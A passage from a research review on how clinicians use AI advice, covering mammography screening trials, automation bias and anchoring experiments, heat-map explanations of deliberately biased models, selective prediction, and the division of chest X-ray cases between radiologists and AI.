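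Some reviews published in 2026 still describe the interval-cancer results as pending. Ciurescu and colleagues did so in September, almost eight months after the results appeared, because their search covered only literature published through the end of 2025. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) includes the results and cites an Italian guideline panel that suggests using AI to choose between single and double reading.

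It is uncertain whether other programmes would gain as much, because a single centre read all the images, the X-rays all came from one make of machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Hernström and colleagues cite two other studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to a single reader increased detection by only 4 to 5% compared with double reading. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from different software or from showing radiologists the scores and marks while they read.

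### What the radiologists overrode

The radiologists rejected most of the software's strongest warnings. The software labelled roughly the top 1% of examinations "extra high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the full trial they recalled 38.9% of the 655 women with this label. In the first stage they recalled 189 of 490, and 136 of them had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased recalls in the AI group by about a third. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate stayed low because radiologists made the final decision.

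The results do not show how many of those 301 overrides were correct. If a woman was diagnosed within two years, the radiologist may have dismissed a visible cancer, or the cancer may have grown later in a different place. If she was not diagnosed, she could still have a slow-growing cancer. The results also do not show what the same radiologist would have decided without the score, because the score was visible from the start.

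The trial compared two ways of organising the reading, and comparing total detections can hide cancers missed because of the AI. Suppose the AI led radiologists to find 90 cancers that double reading would have missed, but to overlook 14 that double reading would have found. The difference would still be 76 more cancers detected, as it was in the trial. Those 14 women would have been better off in the other group, but nobody could identify them. The trial also cannot show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks, or the second reader for high-risk images.

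Radiologists may have come to trust the software more as the trial went on. Cancer detection was 20% higher with AI in the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the software, and perhaps trusted it more after seeing that women it had flagged did have cancer. The change could also be due to chance. If trust did grow, it may have made radiologists less likely to question a low score. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could lead to over-reliance in later use.

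### Experiments with wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues used a simulated AI to test how wrong advice affects radiologists, so they knew which suggestions were wrong. According to the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The simulated AI suggested the correct category for all of the first ten mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

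Wrong AI suggestions harmed radiologists' performance at every level of experience. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct, but in fewer than 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, dropped from 82% to 45.5%.

These figures compare cases with correct and incorrect suggestions, not reading with and without AI, so part of the gap may arise because correct suggestions helped radiologists. The ten correct answers at the start may also have encouraged trust. A wrong category can be too high or too low, so the figures do not separate missed cancers from false alarms.

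An experiment at the University of Nottingham does separate them, using real mistakes made by a commercial AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. They read the cases without AI, then again six weeks later with it. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 showed cancer and six were healthy.

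On the 14 cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% unaided to 39% when they could see the software's output. A typical reader therefore overlooked four or five cancers that they would have caught unaided. The main reason for having a human check is to catch cancers the software misses, and people can find most of them when they work without its output.

On the 14 false alarms, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. Specificity was low even without the software, so these healthy breasts looked suspicious to people as well. The software marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100, so a mark could come with a low score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers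 marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The readers probably took such low scores as a sign that the spot was harmless.

With both kinds of error, the readers recalled fewer women when they had the software. Every reader did the unaided round first, so a general tendency to recall fewer women in the second round would produce the same pattern. That seems unlikely to explain all of a 32-point drop, but a study that varied the order of the rounds could rule it out.

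### Where the readers looked

Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes paused less often when the software had missed a cancer (0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 unaided). When the software raised a false alarm, each pause was slightly shorter (0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56). Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that readers' gaze did not change when the software was right.

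The AuntMinnieEurope commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* attributes the lost sensitivity to readers searching less. But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was nothing because the software had not marked it. In that case, telling readers to search the whole image would help less than getting them to commit to a judgement before they see the marks.

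Jessie Gommers, who led the final MASAI report, also worked on an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). In it, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that accuracy was higher with AI, though average sensitivity and specificity did not clearly differ. With AI, radiologists spent more time looking at areas that contained a lesion and less on the rest of the breast.

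The two studies may reflect the same habit of looking mainly where the software points. This is efficient if the software has marked the cancer, but if it has missed the cancer, radiologists pay less attention to the part of the breast where the cancer is. Gommers told AuntMinnie, in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that her team was testing whether radiologists should see the AI's output immediately or only when they ask for it.

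### Why the trial and the experiments can both be right

Researchers choose the cases in these experiments to include many AI errors. The simulated AI in Cologne was wrong in 30% of the main cases. In Nottingham the software was wrong in 28 of 60 cases (47%) and missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Researchers need this many errors to measure the effect of wrong advice with a few dozen cases and a few readers, but the average result in the test set is therefore a poor estimate of the average result in a clinic.

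The overall harm from the bias depends on how often the software misses a cancer. The table below shows how many more of the other cancers readers would have to find to make up for the loss if their sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on every cancer the software misses, as in Nottingham. For Norway and Malmö, "missed" means a Transpara score below 10. The Norwegian figures come from a study described below and include interval cancers, while the Malmö figures include only cancers found at screening.

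| Per 100 cancers | Nottingham test set | Norway | Malmö |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the software | 35 | 22 | 15 |
| Lost by readers as a result | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Extra cancers needed among the rest | 11 of 65 (17%) | 7 of 78 (9%) | 5 of 85 (6%) |

In Malmö, a modest improvement on the cancers that the software rated highly would outweigh a serious loss on the others. This calculation is rough, because the systems and thresholds differ and a score of 8 or 9 still comes with marks that can help the reader. But it shows that a 29% gain in detection is compatible with a large drop in sensitivity on cancers the software misses.

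The bias could be weaker or stronger in practice than in the experiments. The Nottingham readers had little experience with AI and might learn its weaknesses over time. In MASAI, the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images, which should reduce the effect somewhat. But radiologists in a clinic have few chances to learn where the software fails. Those in the trial found about one cancer per 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. Many of them read about that many mammograms a year in total, so a radiologist might go a year or more without seeing a low score proved wrong. The Nottingham readers still followed the software even though it missed a cancer in almost one case in four.

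Correcting a false alarm is also a different task from correcting a missed cancer. A false alarm gives the radiologist a particular spot to examine, and the MASAI radiologists dismissed 2,459 of the first 2,875 examinations with a score of 10. To correct a miss, the radiologist has to find a cancer that the AI has not marked, in a stack of images that are nearly all normal. Taib's group advises vendors to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. However, lowering the threshold for a mark would lengthen reading times. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time in Nottingham rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

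### When an update changes the meaning of a score

MASAI tested version 1.7 of the software, which the company has since replaced. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. These included 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 200 interval cancers.

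The new version was better overall, with an AUROC of 0.928 for all the cancers, compared with 0.908 for the old one. It gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. If only examinations with a score of 10 went to a second reader, as in MASAI, 47 more of these cancers would be double read with the new version, and only about 5% more examinations would need double reading.

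But the update also lowered the scores of some cancers. Eleven of the cancers found at screening dropped from 10 to a lower score, so under the MASAI rule only one radiologist would have read the images. In three of the eleven, both Norwegian radiologists had rated the images as at least moderately suspicious. Among the interval cancers, 24 dropped from a score of 10 and 23 others rose to 10, so a hospital that compared only the totals, 90 before the update and 89 after, would see almost no change.

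Other scores also changed their meaning. The old version scored 5.0% of examinations as 2, and the new one 9.1%. The number of interval cancers with a score of 2 rose from one to 14. The new version also gave a score of 10 to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled, 963 instead of 774. A radiologist who already found those images suspicious would now more often see a top score that seemed to confirm the suspicion. Larsen and colleagues say that the new version might detect even more cancers than MASAI did, but that its effect on recalls and false positives is unknown.

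Even without an update, the same score may mean different things in different places. With version 1.7, 10.1% of the Norwegian examinations received a score of 10, compared with 7.2% in MASAI. The Norwegian women were older on average and had their X-rays on a different make of machine, and either difference could be the reason. A fixed rule such as "two readers for a score of 10" would therefore lead to different amounts of double reading in the two places, just as one sepsis threshold produces different numbers of alerts in different hospitals.

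Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns, in an editorial on the Nottingham study quoted by Hall, that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software may overlook a change after an update to the AI or the X-ray machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its software on a separate set of images representative of its own patients. Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI mammograms so that researchers could run updated versions of the AI on them. Such tests would show which women get a different score, but not whether radiologists would respond to the new scores as they did to the old ones.

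## Whether explanations help doctors reject a biased model

The readers in the breast screening experiments saw a mark or a score but no reason for it. If the software also showed its reasons, a doctor might notice a bad one and reject the advice. The FDA has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation also helps determine which software is exempt from device review under American law. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice by showing clinicians deliberately flawed models.

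### Models trained on the wrong cue

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They worked online through written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case gave the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians made three diagnoses per case, judging separately how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were to be a cause, because a patient can have more than one of these.

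According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with AI, and then one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI cases included predictions from a standard model, and the other three used models trained to rely on an irrelevant cue. One of these models gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

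Without AI, 73.0% of the diagnoses were correct (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. At these rates, using the AI would improve diagnosis on average only if fewer than about one patient in five got biased advice. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* reports a similar imbalance in an experiment on prescribing antidepressants. Clinicians' accuracy score was 0.357 without advice, 0.299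 with wrong advice and 0.384 with correct advice, though the gain from correct advice could be due to chance.

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, a gain that would undo about a fifth of the damage from the bias. The data are compatible with anything from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment does not prove that the heat maps were useless. An effect at the top of that range would undo nearly two thirds of the damage.

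### What the heat maps showed

The heat maps were saliency maps like those that showed that the COVID-19 detectors were using side markers. The University of Michigan published two examples. In a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map highlighted a part of the lung that doctors would consider relevant. In a patient without pneumonia, the biased model's map highlighted bones, because bone density is related to age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in that patient anyway. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the faulty explanations to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

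Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The clinician probably has to know that the colours show what influenced the prediction, not where the disease is. They then have to notice that the lungs are uncoloured and work out what a model could learn from bones, with no mention of age on the image. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand such maps better than those who treat these patients, and that a web survey differs from a hospital setting.

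Even a clinician who completes all these steps learns only that the model's reason is bad. The model's diagnosis may still be right, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia. The clinician then has to diagnose the patient without help, and the baseline accuracy for that is 73%. So at best, a perfect explanation of a biased model would return accuracy to that baseline.

Heat maps added little for specialists either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. These averages do not show how the surgeons did on the scans where the AI was wrong.

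Explanations seem more useful to people who examine a model before a hospital relies on it than to the doctors who later use it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. On closer examination, one of its strong predictors turned out to be a visit from a priest. A developer can compare hundreds of explanations and investigate anything odd, but a doctor sees one at a time while treating a patient.

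### Physicians who saw the outcomes

A doctor who cannot judge a model's reasoning might still learn from what happens to the patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

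In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 physicians treated 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20), but the average was 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. They also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint. (The second experiment did not include this question.) Physicians who rated the AI as less reliable did not clearly depend less on its labels.

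In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero. The next table shows roughly what a physician with average treatment rates would have seen.

| | Labelled "high" | Labelled "low" |
|---|---|---|
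| Treated | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Recovered after treatment | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Not treated | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Recovered without treatment | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| Recovery rate, treated or not | 70% | 70% |

This physician saw about 16 treated patients recover in one group and eight in the other, entirely because the physician had treated more patients in the first group. That difference looks like support for the labels. To discover that the drug was useless, the physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but only six or seven patients labeled "high" went untreated. A doctor who always followed the advice would have had no untreated patients in that group for comparison.

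Outcomes can appear to confirm a false label. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" patients would recover, a difference due only to the "low" group receiving the drug less often. If physicians had treated both groups at the higher rate, about five more of the 30 "low" patients would have recovered. A hospital that compared recoveries in the two groups would conclude that the AI was working well. The records of pneumonia patients with asthma were similarly misleading because the patients' survival depended on the treatment doctors chose to give them.

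Learning from outcomes is probably harder on a real ward, where results may arrive weeks later and untreated patients differ from treated ones in other ways. But doctors on a ward can also draw on medical histories, test results and previous knowledge of the disease, none of which the physicians in the experiments had. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the labels, since doctors learn to rely on established protocols. They also suspect that physicians would have given more weight to the outcomes if they had been told the AI was experimental. This could excuse the treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

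### Automation bias and anchoring in pathology

A doctor can also move towards a wrong answer without adopting it. This can happen through anchoring, in which a number pulls a person's own estimate towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring separately from automation bias. In the study, 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. This percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. One common method requires at least 25%. The participants made their estimates alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

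The researchers counted a reading as automation bias when the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% but the AI's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 readings, or 7%. In another 29 readings, the AI was correct and the participant changed from wrong to right. The 560 include readings where the AI was correct, so participants must have accepted more than 7% of its wrong advice. Some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because people often give a different number when they repeat such an estimate, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure this.

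To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how much weight participants' second estimates gave to their own first estimate (0.55) and to the AI's estimate (0.44). Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, which is about right, and the AI's is 28%. Averaging the two gives 24%, which is anchoring, but the sample stays on the correct side of the threshold. If the AI's estimate is 40%, averaging gives 30%, which puts the sample on the wrong side and so also counts as automation bias.

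Anchoring can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. Participants' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But they also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly.

Automation bias was equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 of 280 readings each. In those readings the average error was larger under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but 19 cases per condition are too few to be sure of the difference. Anchoring was stronger under time pressure, with the weight on the AI's estimate rising from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, which protects them from bad advice but may also lead them to discount good advice.

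Both biases occurred while the screen also showed explanations, including example images and the cells the AI had detected. The experiment had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether they helped.

### When an explanation is worth checking

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if checking them is easier than solving the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), where 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in harder mazes, but not in easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow or when a correct answer paid more. The researchers argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much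 effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

The participants were not clinicians, and a maze has a definite answer that anyone can verify. Still, the principle fits the medical evidence fairly well. A doctor who knows two drugs can quickly check a warning that they interact. A mark on a possible lung nodule shows the radiologist exactly where to look. A heat map covering half a lung saves much less work, because the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia. An explanation is also unlikely to help when the software misses a cancer, because it has marked nothing for the radiologist to check.

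Clinicians who doubt the advice do not always override it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, reports that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones. By the formula for final error, overrides at these rates reduce errors only if the AI is wrong in more than a quarter of cases. To show that explanations make overrides effective, a study therefore has to show that they help clinicians reject more of the wrong advice without also making them reject more of the correct advice, not just that they make clinicians suspicious.

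### Deciding first and withholding doubtful answers

An alternative to explaining AI advice is to show it only after clinicians have made their own judgement, but they may not keep to that judgement. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions and then saw advice presented as AI-generated. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29. The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses in everyday cases from 73.6% to 86.8%.

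These before-and-after figures do not show whether the doctors would have done even worse if they had seen the advice from the start. But when doctors decide first, the hospital can record their decisions before and after the advice and count how often the AI changed a right answer to a wrong one. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures that force people to think, such as a delay before the explanation appears. These measures reduced reliance on both wrong and correct predictions, and participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

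Software can also withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, again using cases of respiratory failure. One group saw all the software's predictions, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The figures below cover only the diagnoses with doubtful predictions, nearly all of which were wrong.

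| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the diseases for which they saw a prediction. Omissions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

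Hospital software would probably do worse at choosing which predictions to withhold. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. Hospital software has to estimate which of its predictions are likely to be wrong, so it would show some wrong ones. Even with the study's nearly ideal selection, clinicians more often left out a treatment the patient needed. Jabbour and colleagues warn that in respiratory failure, leaving out a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

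## Radiologists who discount correct advice, and the alternative of sorting cases

When software withholds doubtful predictions, the clinician still makes every decision. A hospital could go further and divide the cases, letting the software decide some alone and doctors decide the rest without seeing its advice. The main argument for this comes from an experiment in which radiologists had access to an AI more accurate than most of them, but on average did no better with it than without it.

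### An accurate AI that did not help on average

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists read some X-rays with the AI's predictions and some without. They also had the patient's clinical history for some and not for others.

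Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. But 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments, and another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated assessments show how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

Most of the findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at another hospital to estimate the probability of each finding and counted it as present if their average was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with those specialists. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

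The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical rule that combined its prediction with a radiologist's own estimate would have reached 0.88. When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own probabilities were 18% closer to those predictions but no closer on average to the specialists' verdict, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history reduced their average distance from the verdict by 4%.

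The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that nothing was there. These losses are surprising because a person who combines information correctly should never do worse on average with more of it.

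### Too little weight, and the same evidence counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both were based on the same X-ray.

A small example shows why the second error matters. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The radiologist can see a shadow on some of the X-rays, and the AI gives each patient a 9%, 30% or 75% probability of having it.

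| | Sick | Healthy | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, AI gives 75% | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Shadow, AI gives 30% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| No shadow, AI gives 30% | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| No shadow, AI gives 9% | 65 | 635 | 9% |

The AI's probabilities are accurate. For example, of the 200 patients it gives a 30% chance of being sick, 60 are sick. A radiologist who sees a shadow and knows nothing else should estimate a 50% chance, because 120 of the 240 patients with a shadow are sick.

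Now the radiologist learns that the AI gives this patient a 30% chance of having the disease. This should lower the radiologist's estimate from even odds to 32%, as the table shows, because the AI's figure already takes the shadow into account and is low for a patient who has one. But 30% is above the 20% of all patients who have the disease, so it looks like further evidence of illness. In odds (sick patients divided by healthy ones), 30% is 3/7 and the starting point is 1/4, so the AI's prediction appears to multiply the odds by about 1.7. A radiologist who applies this factor to their own even odds gets 63%.

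Agarwal and colleagues estimated both errors with an equation for the radiologist's final odds:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds)

The AI factor is the multiplier from the example. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d equal to 1 and would correct the factor for the overlap. In the best-fitting model, radiologists used the uncorrected factor, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The next table applies these weights to a radiologist who has seen a shadow.

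| | AI gives 30% | AI gives 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 32% | 75% |
| Treating the AI as independent, full weight | 63% | 92% |
| Treating the AI as independent, weight of 0.26 | 53% | 66% |

In this example the two errors partly cancel, so persuading the radiologist to trust the AI more, without explaining the overlap, would make both answers worse. Discounting the AI is therefore not always the error to correct first.

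The real readings followed a similar pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent, and compared the actual errors with and without the AI.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
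|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, no further than it should | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about a quarter of a point, which is why the average effect was close to zero. Radiologists revised downwards when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so fear of being sued for a missed finding, which would lead them to revise only upwards, can't fully explain the results.

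The "correct" answers in this analysis are estimates, based on the assumption that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture all the information that the radiologist took from the image and that overlaps with the AI's prediction. The poor results with uncertain predictions do not depend on this assumption, because they come directly from comparing readings with and without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues' results do depend on the specialists' verdict as the reference standard. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), changing the reference standard led to different conclusions about reliance on AI, even though the readings and the people were the same. Its participants were adolescents rather than clinicians, but the same problem could affect any study that takes its correct answers from the public labels that trained the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used outside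 specialists instead, and they got similar results with several other versions of the standard.

### Which radiologists gain

In the repeated readings, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. A hospital might want to give it only to such radiologists, but they are hard to identify in advance. In an earlier analysis of 140 radiologists from the same experiment, the change in each radiologist's average error with the AI ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase on a 100-point scale. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who gained. Radiologists who were better without the AI generally remained better with it.

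A radiologist who happens to read one set of X-rays badly without the AI will probably do better on them next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, weak readers will seem to gain more from the AI than they do. To avoid this, the analysis of 140 radiologists measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, took a similar precaution in analysing all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it, or about five fewer errors in 1,000 judgements. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and so did those whose confidence matched their accuracy. The link with confidence makes sense, because radiologists who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take the AI's advice. However, it is less certain than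 the link with accuracy, since it could be due to chance in several of Martin's alternative analyses. It also does not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make the AI more useful to them.

Overconfidence seemed to be the main problem in a fact-checking experiment described in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Participants gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

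### Doctors who followed correct alerts

Doctors with less training in reading X-rays may gain more. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments, about half of them general practitioners, to look for a collapsed lung on 20 X-rays. After each answer, the doctors saw the AI's result, with a coloured box around any collapsed lung, and said whether they would order a CT scan. In 339 readings, a doctor at first missed a collapsed lung. The alert led the doctor to say they would order a scan in 211 of these (62%).

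That is a large benefit, but in the other 128 readings the doctor did not order a scan even after a correct alert. The experiment also included no X-ray on which the AI was wrong, so a doctor who accepted every alert would have had a perfect record. The headline result, a rise in planned CT scans from 8% to 27%, is also hard to interpret. Before the alert, the researchers asked about the diagnosis, and they counted a doctor as planning a scan only if the answer was "not sure". A doctor who spotted the collapsed lung immediately and always meant to order a scan would therefore count as having changed plans.

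The kind of advice may explain part of the difference from the radiologists. When the advice is a box around one spot, a doctor can easily check that spot, and a doctor who gets an alert can order a CT scan without having to believe the alert. A probability of 30% alone doesn't show a radiologist what to check.

### Giving each case to the doctor or the machine

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For every level of the prediction, they chose the option with the lowest sum of the harm from wrong decisions and the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10. They counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, based on the radiologists' own choices.

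The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost assigned to a missed finding. At $100, which is very low for most missed diagnoses, a radiologist would have to prevent the equivalent of one missed finding in every ten cases to be worth the fee, so the AI decides nearly every case. As the cost rises, radiologists take more cases, up to 51% for cloudy areas in the lungs. In most of those cases they do best without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray unaided, the division with the fewest harmful errors also saves $4.90 per patient.

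If radiologists combined the information correctly, they would use the AI in many more cases. The AI would then decide only 21% of cases alone, even if a missed finding cost $10,000, and only where a radiologist would have reached the same decision.

The evidence is better for letting the AI rule out disease than for letting it diagnose. When the AI put the probability of disease below 20%, its prediction alone was closer to the specialists' verdict than the assessments of radiologists who could see that prediction. Few patients were given a probability above 80%, so the comparison is unreliable there. The calculation also treats each finding separately, while an X-ray may show several.

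The fact-checking experiment supports a slightly different division of work. Its best policy also automated the cases where the AI was confident, but showed people the AI's prediction in the uncertain ones. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automation, so the two experiments disagree less than they seem to.

Whether to show a doctor the AI's prediction may depend on how much their information overlaps. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who treats the AI's information as independent of their own. If the AI uses mostly different information, its advice still helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a strong one helps. With high overlap, showing the advice is never the best choice, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide instead. A radiologist and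 an AI reading the same X-ray presumably overlap a great deal. They would overlap less if the AI analysed past laboratory results and the radiologist had only the image. This is a theoretical result, and overlap is harder to determine in a real system than in the model.

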